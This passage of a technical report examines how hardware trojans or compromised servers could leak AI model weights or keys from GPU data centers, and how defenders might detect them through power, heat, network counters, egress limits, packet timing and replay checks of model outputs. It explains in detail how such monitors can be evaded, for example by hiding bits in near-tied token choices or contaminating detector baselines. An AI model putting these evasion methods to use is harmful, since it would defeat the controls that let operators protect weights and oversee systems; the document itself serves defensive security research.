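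But a defender can reduce the uncertainty. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that the first result of this kind limited the defender to comparing received power with a threshold. A defender with a better detector can learn the noise level during quiet periods and then notice when it rises. The paper also studies a jammer, a source of interference that doesn't know when the sender is active, and finds conditions in which the jammer protects the sender against any detector. In a data center, a changing workload could hide a trojan's signal in a similar way.

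Unlike the defender in these models, a data center operator controls much of the interference. It can stop the workload, or run a fixed test program whose power it has measured many times. Power readings from Vercellino and colleagues' idle H100s had a scatter of only 0.1 watts. A trojan that signals all the time would contribute to that scatter, so any part of its signal slow enough for the sensor to capture must be smaller than about 0.1 watts on an idle GPU. The operator needs no clean baseline to set this limit, so it holds even if the trojan has been active since installation. The limit doesn't rule out a trojan that signals only while the GPU is working, or a chip that falsifies its readings.

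### Heat is a slower version of the same signal

A trojan can't change a GPU's temperature without changing its power, and temperature responds slowly. The simplest model treats the GPU and its cooler as a filter that passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. If power varies smoothly at frequency f, the filter multiplies the resulting temperature change by

1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

where τ is the time the temperature takes to cover about 63% of the way to its new level after a sudden change in power. As an illustration, let τ be 40 seconds and let each extra watt eventually raise the temperature by 0.12°C. A power variation of 10 watts either side of the mean then has these effects:

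| Frequency | Length of one cycle | Share that passes the filter | Temperature change either side of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 Hz | 17 minutes | 97% | 1.2°C |
| 0.01 Hz | 100 seconds | 37% | 0.44°C |
| 0.1 Hz | 10 seconds | 4% | 0.05°C |
| 1 Hz | 1 second | 0.4% | 0.005°C |

GPU temperature sensors often report in steps of 1°C, 200 times the 0.005°C change from a 1 Hz signal. The signal can still affect the rounded readings if noise moves the temperature across the boundary between two steps, because it then slightly changes how often each value appears. But detecting it this way would take a very large number of readings.

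The model understates how much fast power changes move the temperature sensor, because it gives the whole GPU one response time. The silicon is thin and heats up much faster than the metal cooler attached to it. If 0.02°C of the temperature rise per watt came from a part with a response time of 0.1 seconds, the same 10-watt variation at 1 Hz would move the sensor by about 0.17°C. That is about 35 times the model's figure but still less than one step. A variation of about 60 watts would move the sensor by a full degree.

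*The First Concept and Real-world Deployment of a GPU-based Thermal Covert Channel* showed that real GPUs respond this fast to large changes in load. One program kept the GPU busy to send a 1 and left it idle to send a 0, while a cooperating program read the GPU's temperature sensor. The channel reached 1.38 bits per second on an RTX 2070, a gaming card whose sensor has steps of 1°C. On a Jetson TX2, a small module for embedded devices with steps of 0.5°C, it reached 8.75 bits per second with an error rate below 2%.

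The sending program controlled the whole GPU and switched its load fully on and off. A trojan sharing a data center GPU with a real job can't do that unnoticed, because the swings would be obvious in the power readings and would slow the job. Heat also built up when the program sent several 1s in a row, so the researchers had to limit their messages to short packets. Both devices ran their fans at full speed, and the tests did not cover liquid-cooled server GPUs.

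A defender looking for a thermal channel should therefore start with the power readings, where the same signal is larger and appears sooner. Temperature readings add little when the power readings are reliable.

### What experiments have sent and caught

In *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*, Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026) sent data out of a server rack through the mains. A program they controlled on one server switched its processor between almost no load and full load. A recorder plugged into a nearby outlet on the same circuit measured the electrical noise on the line 100,000 times a second. The noise had a strong component between 30 and 35 kilohertz when the server was idle, which vanished when the server was busy. They suspect that the power supply's fan caused this but haven't confirmed it.

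The channel carried one bit a second. The researchers then added simulated noise to their recordings to test the receiver. When it analyzed slices of about 20 milliseconds, its accuracy was no better than guessing by the time the noise was three times as strong as the recorded signal. With slices of 1.3 seconds and other settings tuned, it still identified the server's state correctly more than 95% of the time when the noise was six times as strong as the signal. The improvement came mainly from the longer slices, which also lowered the maximum data rate.

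This experiment comes closest to the distant receiver in the opening dilemma, but the rack had little other activity during the main tests. Wolf and colleagues ran only preliminary tests with real background load and didn't test any detector. A defender could probably have spotted the transmission easily, because a log of processor use would show a server alternating between 0% and 100% every second. Ordinary data center telemetry is far too slow to capture the 30-to-35-kilohertz component that the attacker reads, so the defender would see only the processor activity that causes it.

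These channels are too slow to steal a large model, as the times calculated from their data rates show:

| Experiment | Sender | Rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a 140-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Program on a server | 1 bit per second | 4.3 minutes | 35,000 years |
| González-Gómez and colleagues, RTX 2070 | Program on the GPU | 1.38 bits per second | 3.1 minutes | 26,000 years |
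| González-Gómez and colleagues, Jetson TX2 | Program on the GPU | 8.75 bits per second | 29 seconds | 4,100 years |

Slow power and heat channels are therefore a greater danger to small secrets than to large ones. If a company stores its weights encrypted and the GPU handles the key, an attacker who already has the encrypted file needs only the 256-bit key.

A defender can disrupt a channel without detecting it. González-Gómez and colleagues wrote a control program that lowers the GPU's clock speed when the temperature rises above a target and raises it when the temperature falls. This blocked the thermal channel and reduced performance by half as much as an earlier method adapted from processors.

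Power smoothing might have a similar effect. Its fixed power floor could hide a trojan's steady draw from the defender, but it could also flatten a slow signal and make it harder for the receiver to read. This too is untested.

In *Enhanced Detection of Thermal Covert Channel Attacks in Multicore Processors*, Dhananjay, Pavlidis and colleagues tested a detector in simulations of a four-core Intel processor. A cooperating program again sent the data, this time by heating one core so that a program on a neighboring core could read the change. An older detector looked for unusually strong rhythms in the number of instructions each core completed. It failed when the sender used a low-power program, because ordinary software produced stronger rhythms than the channel did.

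The new detector measures how much the instruction rate changes from one sample to the next. Switching a program on and off at regular intervals makes these changes evenly spaced, which produces regular peaks in their frequency spectrum. The detector adds up the peaks and raises an alarm if the total is more than two standard deviations above the mean of 1,000 simulated runs without a channel.

At its set threshold, the new detector caught all the simulated channels and raised false alarms in fewer than 2% of clean runs. With the lowest-power program, the older method caught none at its own threshold. Lowering that threshold enough to detect them all caused false alarms in 95% of clean runs. Tests with four more low-power programs gave similar results.

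With 10,000 GPUs checked once an hour, a 2% false alarm rate would produce 4,800 false alarms a day. The test set was also small, at 100 simulated channels and 100 clean runs. Even with no misses among the 100 channels, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

The detector also works only if the sender is software. A hardware trojan can vary the power draw with its own circuits without executing instructions, so an instruction counter would show nothing unusual. A version for GPUs would have to analyze power readings instead, which would also contain strong rhythms from the training steps. The defender could exclude rhythms that match the job's logs and look for others. That might catch simple on-off signalling, but a spread-spectrum signal has no regular rhythm.

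## Would traffic counters and flow records show the data leaving?

A trojan that sends a large model's weights out as ordinary network traffic can copy them in seconds, while leaking them through power or heat would take thousands of years. But the network traffic raises the byte count on every link it crosses.

### The counters along the way

Stolen weights start in GPU memory. In a typical server they have to leave over PCIe, either directly to a network card or through the server's main memory. They could first cross NVLink to another GPU and use that GPU's PCIe link. The network card then sends them through one or more switches to a border router, which connects the data center to outside networks.

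| Step | What rises | Device that keeps the count |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to another GPU, if the data goes that way | NVLink bytes sent and received | Both GPUs and the NVSwitch between them |
| GPU to network card or main memory | PCIe bytes sent | GPU |
| Server to network | Bytes and packets sent | Network card |
| Through each switch | Bytes received on one port and sent on another | Switch |
| Out of the data center | Bytes sent on the outside link, plus a flow record | Border router |

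A compromised GPU might falsify its own counts, but it can't directly change those of the switches and the router.

### Checking that the counts agree

Bytes that leave a network card should arrive at the switch port on the other end of the cable, so the two counts should match. They still match during a leak, because both devices count the stolen bytes. If the counts differ, one of them is wrong or has been falsified.

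To find a leak, the defender has to compare the counts with a separate account of what the server should have sent. For a training job, this can be the job's communication log, a record of each exchange that the software asked for. The trojan's copy is missing from that log because the job never requested it. The unexplained traffic is

U = C − L − hP − K

where C is the number of bytes that arrived at the switch port, L is the number of bytes of data in the job's log, P is the number of packets, h is the size of the headers on each packet, and K is known traffic from other sources. Without a leak, U should be close to zero.

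In the earlier all-reduce example, each GPU sent 39.8 gigabytes per training step. If a step takes 20 seconds, that is about 2 gigabytes a second, or 172 terabytes a day. A leak of 10 kilobytes a second adds 0.86 gigabytes a day, so the check has to be accurate to about five parts in a million to reveal it. Several ordinary effects are larger than that:

- **Headers.** With 60 bytes of headers on every 4,096 bytes of data, headers add about 0.6 gigabytes to each step. With 1,024 bytes of data per packet, they add 2.3 gigabytes. The defender can correct for this almost exactly, because switches count packets as well as bytes.
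- **Retransmissions.** When a packet gets lost, the network card sends it again. The counters include both copies, but the job's log includes the data only once. If the card resends 0.01% of the data, that adds 200 kilobytes a second, 20 times the leak. Many network cards count retransmissions, which allows a partial correction.
- **Storage traffic.** Checkpoints, training data and monitoring all use the network, sometimes through the same card. A checkpoint contains the weights, so saving one can look much like stealing them. The main difference is the destination.
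- **Unsynchronised clocks.** If the defender reads the switch half a second later than the job's log, the switch's total includes an extra gigabyte at the average rate, and more during a burst.

The clock error stays at about a gigabyte whether the defender compares an hour of traffic or a month, while the leak adds another gigabyte every 28 hours. But errors in headers and retransmissions grow with traffic. If they leave 0.1% of the bytes unexplained, a trojan could hide 172 gigabytes a day, which is more than the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier examples.

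The check works much better when the job is paused. The server should then send almost nothing, so even 10 kilobytes a second could stand out. A trojan that leaks only while the job is exchanging data would escape this test.

### What packet sampling catches

Many switches examine only one packet in N, as described earlier. Each packet has a chance of 1 − 1/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that the switch samples at least one packet from a flow of n packets is

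1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

With N = 10,000 and 1,500-byte packets, this gives:

| Data sent | Packets | Expected samples | Chance of at least one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes | 67 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 1 megabyte | 667 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 10 megabytes | 6,667 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 100 megabytes | 66,667 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 1 gigabyte | 666,667 | 67 | Almost certain |

A bulk copy of a large model will therefore appear in the sampled records. But a 256-bit encryption key fits in a single packet, which the switch would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sampling. Unsampled flow records would include that packet, so an operator worried about small secrets needs them at the border, even if sampling is enough elsewhere.

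Splitting a leak among many destinations doesn't change the expected number of samples, but each destination then accounts for only one or two of them, so the leak looks like many small conversations.

### Recorded but not flagged

The 10-kilobyte leak would produce about 58 samples a day, so it would almost certainly be in the record. It might still go unnoticed, because the same switch also samples legitimate traffic.

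The server in the earlier example returns 25 answers a second, each a thousand tokens long, which amounts to only about 110 kilobytes of text a second. However, services often stream answers one token at a time, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the formatting around each token adds about 200 bytes. Streaming would therefore raise the server's traffic to about 5.1 megabytes a second, or 440 gigabytes a day. If each token travels in its own packet, the switch takes 216,000 samples a day from this server's legitimate traffic, compared with 58 from the leak.

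The leak is 0.2% of the server's traffic, so a change in how the service packages tokens could easily hide it. If 1% of tokens shared a wrapper with another token, traffic would fall by 50 kilobytes a second, five times the size of the leak. The leak is an even smaller share of a whole data center's traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that inference providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out.

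In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small traffic monitor to distinguish training from inference, as a treaty inspector might. They weren't looking for stolen data, but their monitor shows how alarm rules can miss what counters record. Every 15 seconds, it stored network card and PCIe counts from a cluster of two servers with two A100s each.

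Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. The researchers set one alarm at 1 megabyte a second and another at 2 gigabytes an hour. A leak of 10 kilobytes a second would double the inference traffic between the servers but total only 36 megabytes an hour, so neither alarm would go off. A detector that compared the link's traffic with its own baseline would have a better chance, but it would need data on what the servers were running, because generating images instead of text produced peaks of 700 kilobytes a second.

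The monitor also flagged legitimate traffic, because loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded the 1-megabyte limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing for infrequent bursts or measuring totals over a longer period. They found alarms based on hourly volume more reliable than alarms based on momentary rates, which can miss a transfer that falls between two readings. But the hourly rule would let through almost 48 gigabytes a day, enough to move the 140-gigabyte model in three days.

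Flow records can help when traffic volume doesn't, because they include the destination. A training cluster has few reasons to contact an unfamiliar outside address, so even a small transfer to one is suspicious. A public inference service, however, sends data to new customers all day, so if the thief is one of them, the destination looks normal.

### Why the outside link is easier to watch

In these examples, one GPU in training sends 172 terabytes a day to other GPUs, while a whole inference server sends 0.44 terabytes a day to customers. The same leak would therefore be about 400 times larger as a share of the inference server's outgoing traffic than of the training GPU's. Training traffic rarely needs to leave the data center, so an operator can block everything except a short list of approved destinations.

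The outside link is also easier to monitor. Traffic between GPUs spreads over thousands of cables, some of them inside servers, and flow records don't cover NVLink or native InfiniBand. Traffic to the outside has to pass through a few routers that can produce flow records for all of it. Cankaya and colleagues chose this point for their proposed inspection gateway because it is a bottleneck between the hardware and the outside world.

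The operator can also predict how many bytes should go out to customers by logging how many tokens each one received, much as it can predict training traffic from the communication log. This works only if the token log comes from a machine that the trojan doesn't control.

A border router can't show which GPU a leak came from, because it only identifies the server or gateway that sent the packets. The defender would have to trace the traffic back through the internal counters. Monitoring the border also misses data sent to a receiver inside the building, such as a tampered storage server that someone later carries out.

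### Limits on outgoing data

An operator can cap how much data leaves instead of trying to recognise a leak. An early proposal, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, relies on the weights being large. It predicts that the data a model's inference servers send out over the model's lifetime will probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. If so, an attacker would have to take over a substantial share of the outgoing bandwidth to steal the weights quickly.

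The limit on outgoing data can't be lower than what customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit alone would delay a theft by about a day. In a comment on the post, a reader put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes, counting output per data center.

The one-day estimate assumes that the thief can use the entire allowance. If customers still get their answers, only the spare capacity is available. With a limit of L bytes a day, honest traffic of D bytes and a model of S bytes, the theft takes

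S / (L − D)

days. If the limit is 20% above honest traffic of 1 terabyte, a 1-terabyte model takes five days. A thief who displaced the customers' traffic could finish in 20 hours, but the failed requests would probably alert the operator.

The limit slows a leak more when the server has less legitimate traffic to send. The example server sends 440 gigabytes a day, so a limit 20% above that would leave 88 gigabytes a day for a leak, enough to send out the 140-gigabyte model in 1.6 days. But almost all of the 440 gigabytes is formatting. If a separate gateway added the formatting after the limited link, the server would need to send only 9.7 gigabytes of text a day. With the same 20% margin, leaking the model would then take 72 days, or longer if the text were compressed.

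Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has limited the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". The company introduced them in May 2025 among more than 100 new security controls and described them as more experimental than most. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems. It also found that setting the limits forced it to work out how data was already leaving its systems.

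In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed the controls and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. They were also among the ten controls in its August report, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report's public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. None of these documents gives the limit in bytes, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

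Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals, corporate spies and other attackers without a state's resources. Their scope excludes state programs that target the company specifically, and a trojan inserted at a foundry would probably come from such a program. The limit on the link would still slow the leak, because it applies to all traffic regardless of source.

Anthropic is moving toward stricter isolation. In May 2026, it was skeptical after early discussions that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, according to its *Previous goals*. By October 19, it had built prototype environments and planned to put inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future".

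### Packet timing and unused fields

A trojan can evade byte limits and byte counts by hiding data in packets the server was going to send anyway. It could use header fields whose values are partly arbitrary, such as a connection's initial sequence number, or the padding that fills out short packets. It could also encode data by changing the gaps between packets. *CYPRESS* (2025) points out that a covert channel that generates its own packets risks exposure through the added traffic, which these methods avoid.

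Researchers have been building statistical tests for timing channels for over 20 years. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields proposed an influential one in *IP Covert Timing Channels* (2004). It divides a stream of packets into windows and calculates the standard deviation σ of the gaps in each. For every pair of windows i and j, it then calculates

|σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ

and measures how widely the results are spread. Ordinary traffic changes over time, so the spread is large. A simple channel that keeps using the same few gaps produces similar windows and a small spread. The test worked on simple channels but was less reliable when the sender varied its timing or when other traffic added noise.

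In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (2007), Gianvecchio and Wang measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of the gaps between packets, both on their own and given the preceding gaps. A channel that copies the usual mix of short and long gaps can pass the first test, but it may still put them in an unusual order, which changes the second measure. Together, the two measures detected the channels Gianvecchio and Wang tested, including some that earlier tests missed.

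These results come from general internet traffic. In a GPU cluster, packet timing depends on the job, the layout of the model and congestion, so a baseline from web traffic would be little help. The radio trojan described at the start, which hid data in packet timing, also evaded the existing tests.

Ordinary telemetry can't supply the data for these tests. The tests need the time gap between each packet and the next, but a port counter gives only totals, and a flow record gives only the times of the first and last packets. Packet sampling loses almost all the gaps, because the switch has to pick two packets in a row to capture one. With one packet in 10,000 sampled, that happens about once in 100 million packets. The example server sends 2.16 billion packets a day, so sampling would capture about 22 gaps a day. Flow records include port numbers, but not padding or sequence numbers.

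Recording every packet's arrival time is possible but takes a lot of storage. A busy 100-gigabit link can carry 62.5 million 200-byte packets a second. At 8 bytes each, the timestamps would take up 43 terabytes a day.

Disrupting these channels may be easier than detecting them. *Hiding the Trees in the Forest* (2026) notes that noise and congestion already make timing channels slow and unreliable. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would go further by overwriting the free header fields with random values, setting padding to zero, and briefly holding packets to release them on a fixed schedule. They designed it to let rival countries check each other's data centers, but an operator that distrusts its own GPUs could use it too.

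Some timing information would still get through. If the gateway collects packets for 10 milliseconds at a time, a sender can still vary how many arrive in each window. On a 100-gigabit link with 200-byte packets, the count can take about 625,000 values, enough for 19 bits per window, or about 240 bytes a second. At that rate, sending the 140-gigabyte model would take about 19 years. A sender that controls many connections could send much more by changing the order in which their packets leave, so the design also fixes that order and the number of packets per connection. Nobody has built and tested the complete device.

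### Data hidden in the answers

The gateway can't remove data hidden in the model's words, because customers need those words. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token, and a compromised server can pick among them to encode the weights. The answers remain readable and the byte counts look normal.

Rinberg and colleagues check for this by running the prompt again on a trusted server. The model chooses tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so the trusted server should choose the same tokens when given the same prompt and seed. But small rounding differences between GPUs sometimes change the choice when two tokens have almost equal scores, and a thief can hide data in those choices.

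For one 30-billion-weight model, the researchers found that checking cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. If a company sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Cankaya and colleagues convert the same result to about 0.1 bits per token, but estimate that a thief could take a model of that size in under three days. They assume the thief controls 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, which gives the thief far more text to hide data in.

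The time a trojan needs to leak a model therefore depends heavily on the number of infected chips. At the same rates, one GPU leaks 25 bytes a second and needs 178 years to send the 140-gigabyte model, while a thousand GPUs, each sending a different part, need 65 days.

These checks also have to avoid false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that honest servers disagreed with the replay on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, depending on the model. They tested a rule, based on Rinberg and colleagues' classifier, that raised an alarm at the first token labelled dangerous. It flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 responses each. Even one false alarm per 10,000 tokens would produce about five in a stream of 250 responses of 200 tokens each.

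Their own detector accumulates evidence across responses. It looks for mismatches where the leading tokens were not nearly tied, since rounding is less likely to explain those. After each response, it multiplies its running score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ controls how strongly each response counts. The detector does this for seven definitions of "nearly tied" and averages the scores. On honest traffic, the average score starts at 1 and has no tendency to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches the alarm level of 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 0.5% for a poor estimate of q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the detector runs.

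That is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% false alarm rate per check. If 10,000 GPUs each had their own detector, on average at most about 100 would ever raise a false alarm. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used to estimate q.

The detector caught every leaking stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed could restrict the changes to near-ties, and detection then depended on the model:

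| Model | Hidden bits per token | Leaking streams flagged within 250 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

No honest stream triggered an alarm, though the researchers built all the streams by resampling a limited set of responses. The leak rates that went undetected are too low for one GPU to leak a large model. But at 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit key takes only about 8,400 tokens, or about four seconds of output from a GPU producing 2,000 tokens a second.

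Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It also began signing its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one rare, harmless error. These methods should also reveal a trojan that changes a model's choice of tokens, since replaying the outputs on a trusted server can detect changes made by either software or hardware. But that server must not contain the same trojan, which may be hard to guarantee if an operator buys all its GPUs from one supplier.

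## What have detectors built on GPU telemetry caught in experiments?

Researchers have built detectors for hidden training runs, software attacks and faulty settings on GPUs, and one team has simulated the theft of model weights. None tried to find a hardware trojan in a data center GPU. Their experiments are still the best evidence on how such detectors perform, but most of the activity the detectors caught used much more of a GPU than a trojan would.

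### Telling training from other work

The most developed detectors come from research on agreements to limit large-scale AI training. An inspector would need to know whether a GPU is training a model, even if its operator says it is only running inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from readings that NVML already provides. Once a second, they recorded power, temperature, two clock speeds, GPU and memory utilization, the amount of memory in use, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Their data cover nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and about 117 GPU-hours.

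The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then used labelled examples to train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It was 98.2% accurate at judging whether a GPU was training, with a false positive rate of 3.06%. Its accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99% for GPU models missing from its training data.

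Rahman and Tajdari then disguised the training in 20 different ways over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one type out of its training data at a time. Accuracy stayed above 90% on 15 of the 20 types. It fell to 43% and 87% on the two designed by an evader who could study the classifier's inner workings, and to 59% on one that simply kept GPU utilization low. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. Nobody has examples of real GPU trojans to train on, so the results for unfamiliar disguises are more relevant here.

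Some disguises also made the computer's main processor work harder, which GPU readings can't show. A smart plug at the wall revealed this extra work on one desktop computer, where equipment other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts under those disguises, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current to a single H200 with a coil clamped around its supply cable, instead of using the GPU's own readings. They sampled the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds per recording. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Accuracy was about 95% when they cut the sampling rate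 to 38,000 readings a second, which is still thousands of times faster than NVML's power readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector relied heavily on one phase of training, the optimizer update, when power dips. When that phase filled only about 1% of the five-second recording and inference filled most of the rest, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. The detector calculated its statistics over the whole recording, and such a short event hardly changed them. Adding a rule that looked for a brief, deep dip with the right frequencies raised detection to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp could write that rule because they knew what an optimizer update looks like, but a defender looking for an unknown trojan wouldn't know what pattern to look for.

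### A detector fitted only to permitted work

A one-class detector doesn't need examples of unwanted activity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one with a similar probe on a single H200. The probe recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 samples a second. The model was small, with 168 million weights.

The detector was an isolation forest, which splits data repeatedly at random and gives unusual data points higher scores because they end up alone after fewer splits. Kimpson fitted the forest to five-second windows of telemetry from inference and idling, the work the operator had declared. Kimpson then used separate recordings of permitted work to set the threshold so that only 5% of their windows exceeded it. When the detector ran continuously, it scored a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm if three of five successive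 windows exceeded the threshold.

To test the detector, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting 5.1 seconds to four minutes among periods of inference. Kimpson counted all 188 fully recorded episodes as caught, including 47 that began when an alarm was already active. For the others, the median delay before the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

In three more recordings, training and inference ran as two processes that took turns on the GPU. Training had a target share of 25%, 50% or 75% of the GPU's time. The detector flagged every window that contained a complete training step. This setup is closer to a trojan leaking beside a real workload, but the recordings did not test target shares below 25%.

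### How many alarms would a large fleet raise?

Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would raise

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400

alarms an hour, or about three a second. No security team could investigate them all.

However, a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour across the fleet.

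The recordings also consist mostly of idle time. The table gives Kimpson's upper bounds for each kind of work, with the last column multiplied up to 100,000 GPUs:

| Permitted work | Hours monitored | Alarms | Upper bound per GPU-hour | Upper bound for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text (decode) | 0.475 | 0 | 6.3 | 630,000 an hour |
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | 0.6 | 60,000 an hour |

The decode row matters more for a busy data center, but it is based on less than half an hour of readings. The test day included no permitted prefill.

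A fleet would also vary much more than one GPU running one small model. A software update, for example, might change the power pattern of every inference server at once and set off many alarms together. Kimpson found that even one GPU's pattern varied between days. A detector with a baseline from about four minutes of one decode recording flagged 11% of the rest of that recording and 29% of decode from other days. The main detector did better because its baseline covered several days.

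Suppose an operator with 100,000 GPUs could investigate ten false alarms a day. That allows one false alarm per 240,000 GPU-hours, a rate about 27,000 times lower than Kimpson's. The operator would need about 720,000 GPU-hours without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this target. That would take one GPU 82 years but the whole fleet just over seven hours. Large operators could therefore measure false alarm rates far better than any published experiment has, as long as they could tell which alarms were false.

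Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would raise even more alarms. If its 3.06% false positive rate applied to every 30-second window, it would raise 3.7 false alarms an hour for each GPU. Requiring several flagged windows in a row would reduce false alarms but could miss short leaks.

### When the baseline already contains the leak

Kimpson also added windows of training to the recordings of permitted work and measured how well the detector still worked. A dishonest operator might contaminate the baseline this way by secretly training a model while an inspector records it.

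The threshold was easy to corrupt. It is set so that 5% of the windows in its recordings can score above it. Once training makes up about 5% of those windows, it fills that top 5%, and the threshold rises to the level of the training scores. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold, detection of the hidden run in which training was meant to take half the GPU's time fell from 100% to zero.

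A stricter limit on false alarms makes this problem worse. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, four windows of training in the threshold recordings were enough to blind the detector. A large fleet would need a limit far below 1% to keep the number of alarms manageable, so even a tiny amount of unwanted activity in those recordings could have the same effect.

When the other part of the baseline, the recordings used to fit the detector, contained training, the detector instead learned to treat it as normal and gave similar activity low scores. With 50 windows of training in this data, 7% of the total, the detector flagged no windows from a separate run that trained all of a model's weights. It still flagged every window of LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

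In both cases, alarms on permitted work stayed as frequent or became rarer, so an operator would have had no sign that the detector had stopped working.

A trojan that has leaked since delivery would be present in all of the baseline, not just 5% or 7% of it. One that leaks only occasionally would affect only some of the recordings, but that could be enough to weaken detection. The exact percentages come from training on one GPU and may not apply to a trojan, but a contaminated baseline is still a problem because any one-class detector learns what is normal from the data it is given. *Refine* (2025), a study of supercomputer monitoring, similarly criticizes traditional unsupervised detectors for assuming that their training data contains no anomalies.

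Kimpson recommends checking such a detector with a positive control, meaning activity it ought to flag. The control has to be about as hard to detect as the hidden activity. After the 18 windows had hidden one run completely, the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training windows, so ordinary training would have been a misleading control. To test a trojan detector, a defender could have software copy data off the GPU at a known rate, but passing that test wouldn't show that the detector could catch a trojan that left a fainter trace.

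One experiment did distinguish a permanently active trojan without using a clean chip as a reference. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes measurements from a small electromagnetic probe held near an encryption circuit. The trojan leaked the key through the spread-spectrum technique described earlier. The researchers analyzed the frequencies in 500 recordings over time windows of different lengths, and counted how many bell curves they needed to describe each result. The number changed considerably with window length for the clean circuit. It was lower and more stable for the circuit with the trojan, at about three for windows of medium length.

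The reasoning is that a constant leak adds a constant pattern at every time scale. But Tahghigh and Salmani compared only one clean circuit with one infected circuit, set no alarm threshold and reported no false alarm rate. A clean GPU that repeats the same multiplication for hours might also look unusually stable. The method would need testing on many clean chips and workloads before a low, stable count could be evidence of a trojan.

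### Software attacks and faulty settings

Some detectors check whether a known program is running as it should. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used a GPU's performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions and memory reads. It recorded programs under trusted conditions and split each recording into kernels, the separate tasks a program sends to the GPU. It then compared later runs with the trusted recordings kernel by kernel and raised an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

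They tested four attacks on a V100 and a gaming card, with 100 clean and 100 attacked runs of each program. The results are averages across programs:

| Attack | What it does | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Makes the GPU run the attacker's code | 96% | 9% |
| Mind control | Skips or disables part of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | Accesses memory rapidly to flip stored bits | 100% | 4% |
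| Slowdown | Blocks parts of memory to delay other programs | 100% | 4% |

Short kernels caused the most trouble. For one sorting program, the counters gave fewer than 20 readings per kernel, and the false alarm rate reached 25%. Running a simple program beside one neural network also reduced the similarity between the network's runs from 0.98 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Almusaddar and colleagues say this could increase false alarms.

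All four attacks were software that changed which instructions the GPU executed or how it used memory. A trojan's circuits need not execute any instructions, though memory counters might still record its extra reads if those passed through the part of the chip that counts them. The method also assumes that the counters are trustworthy and the reference recordings are clean.

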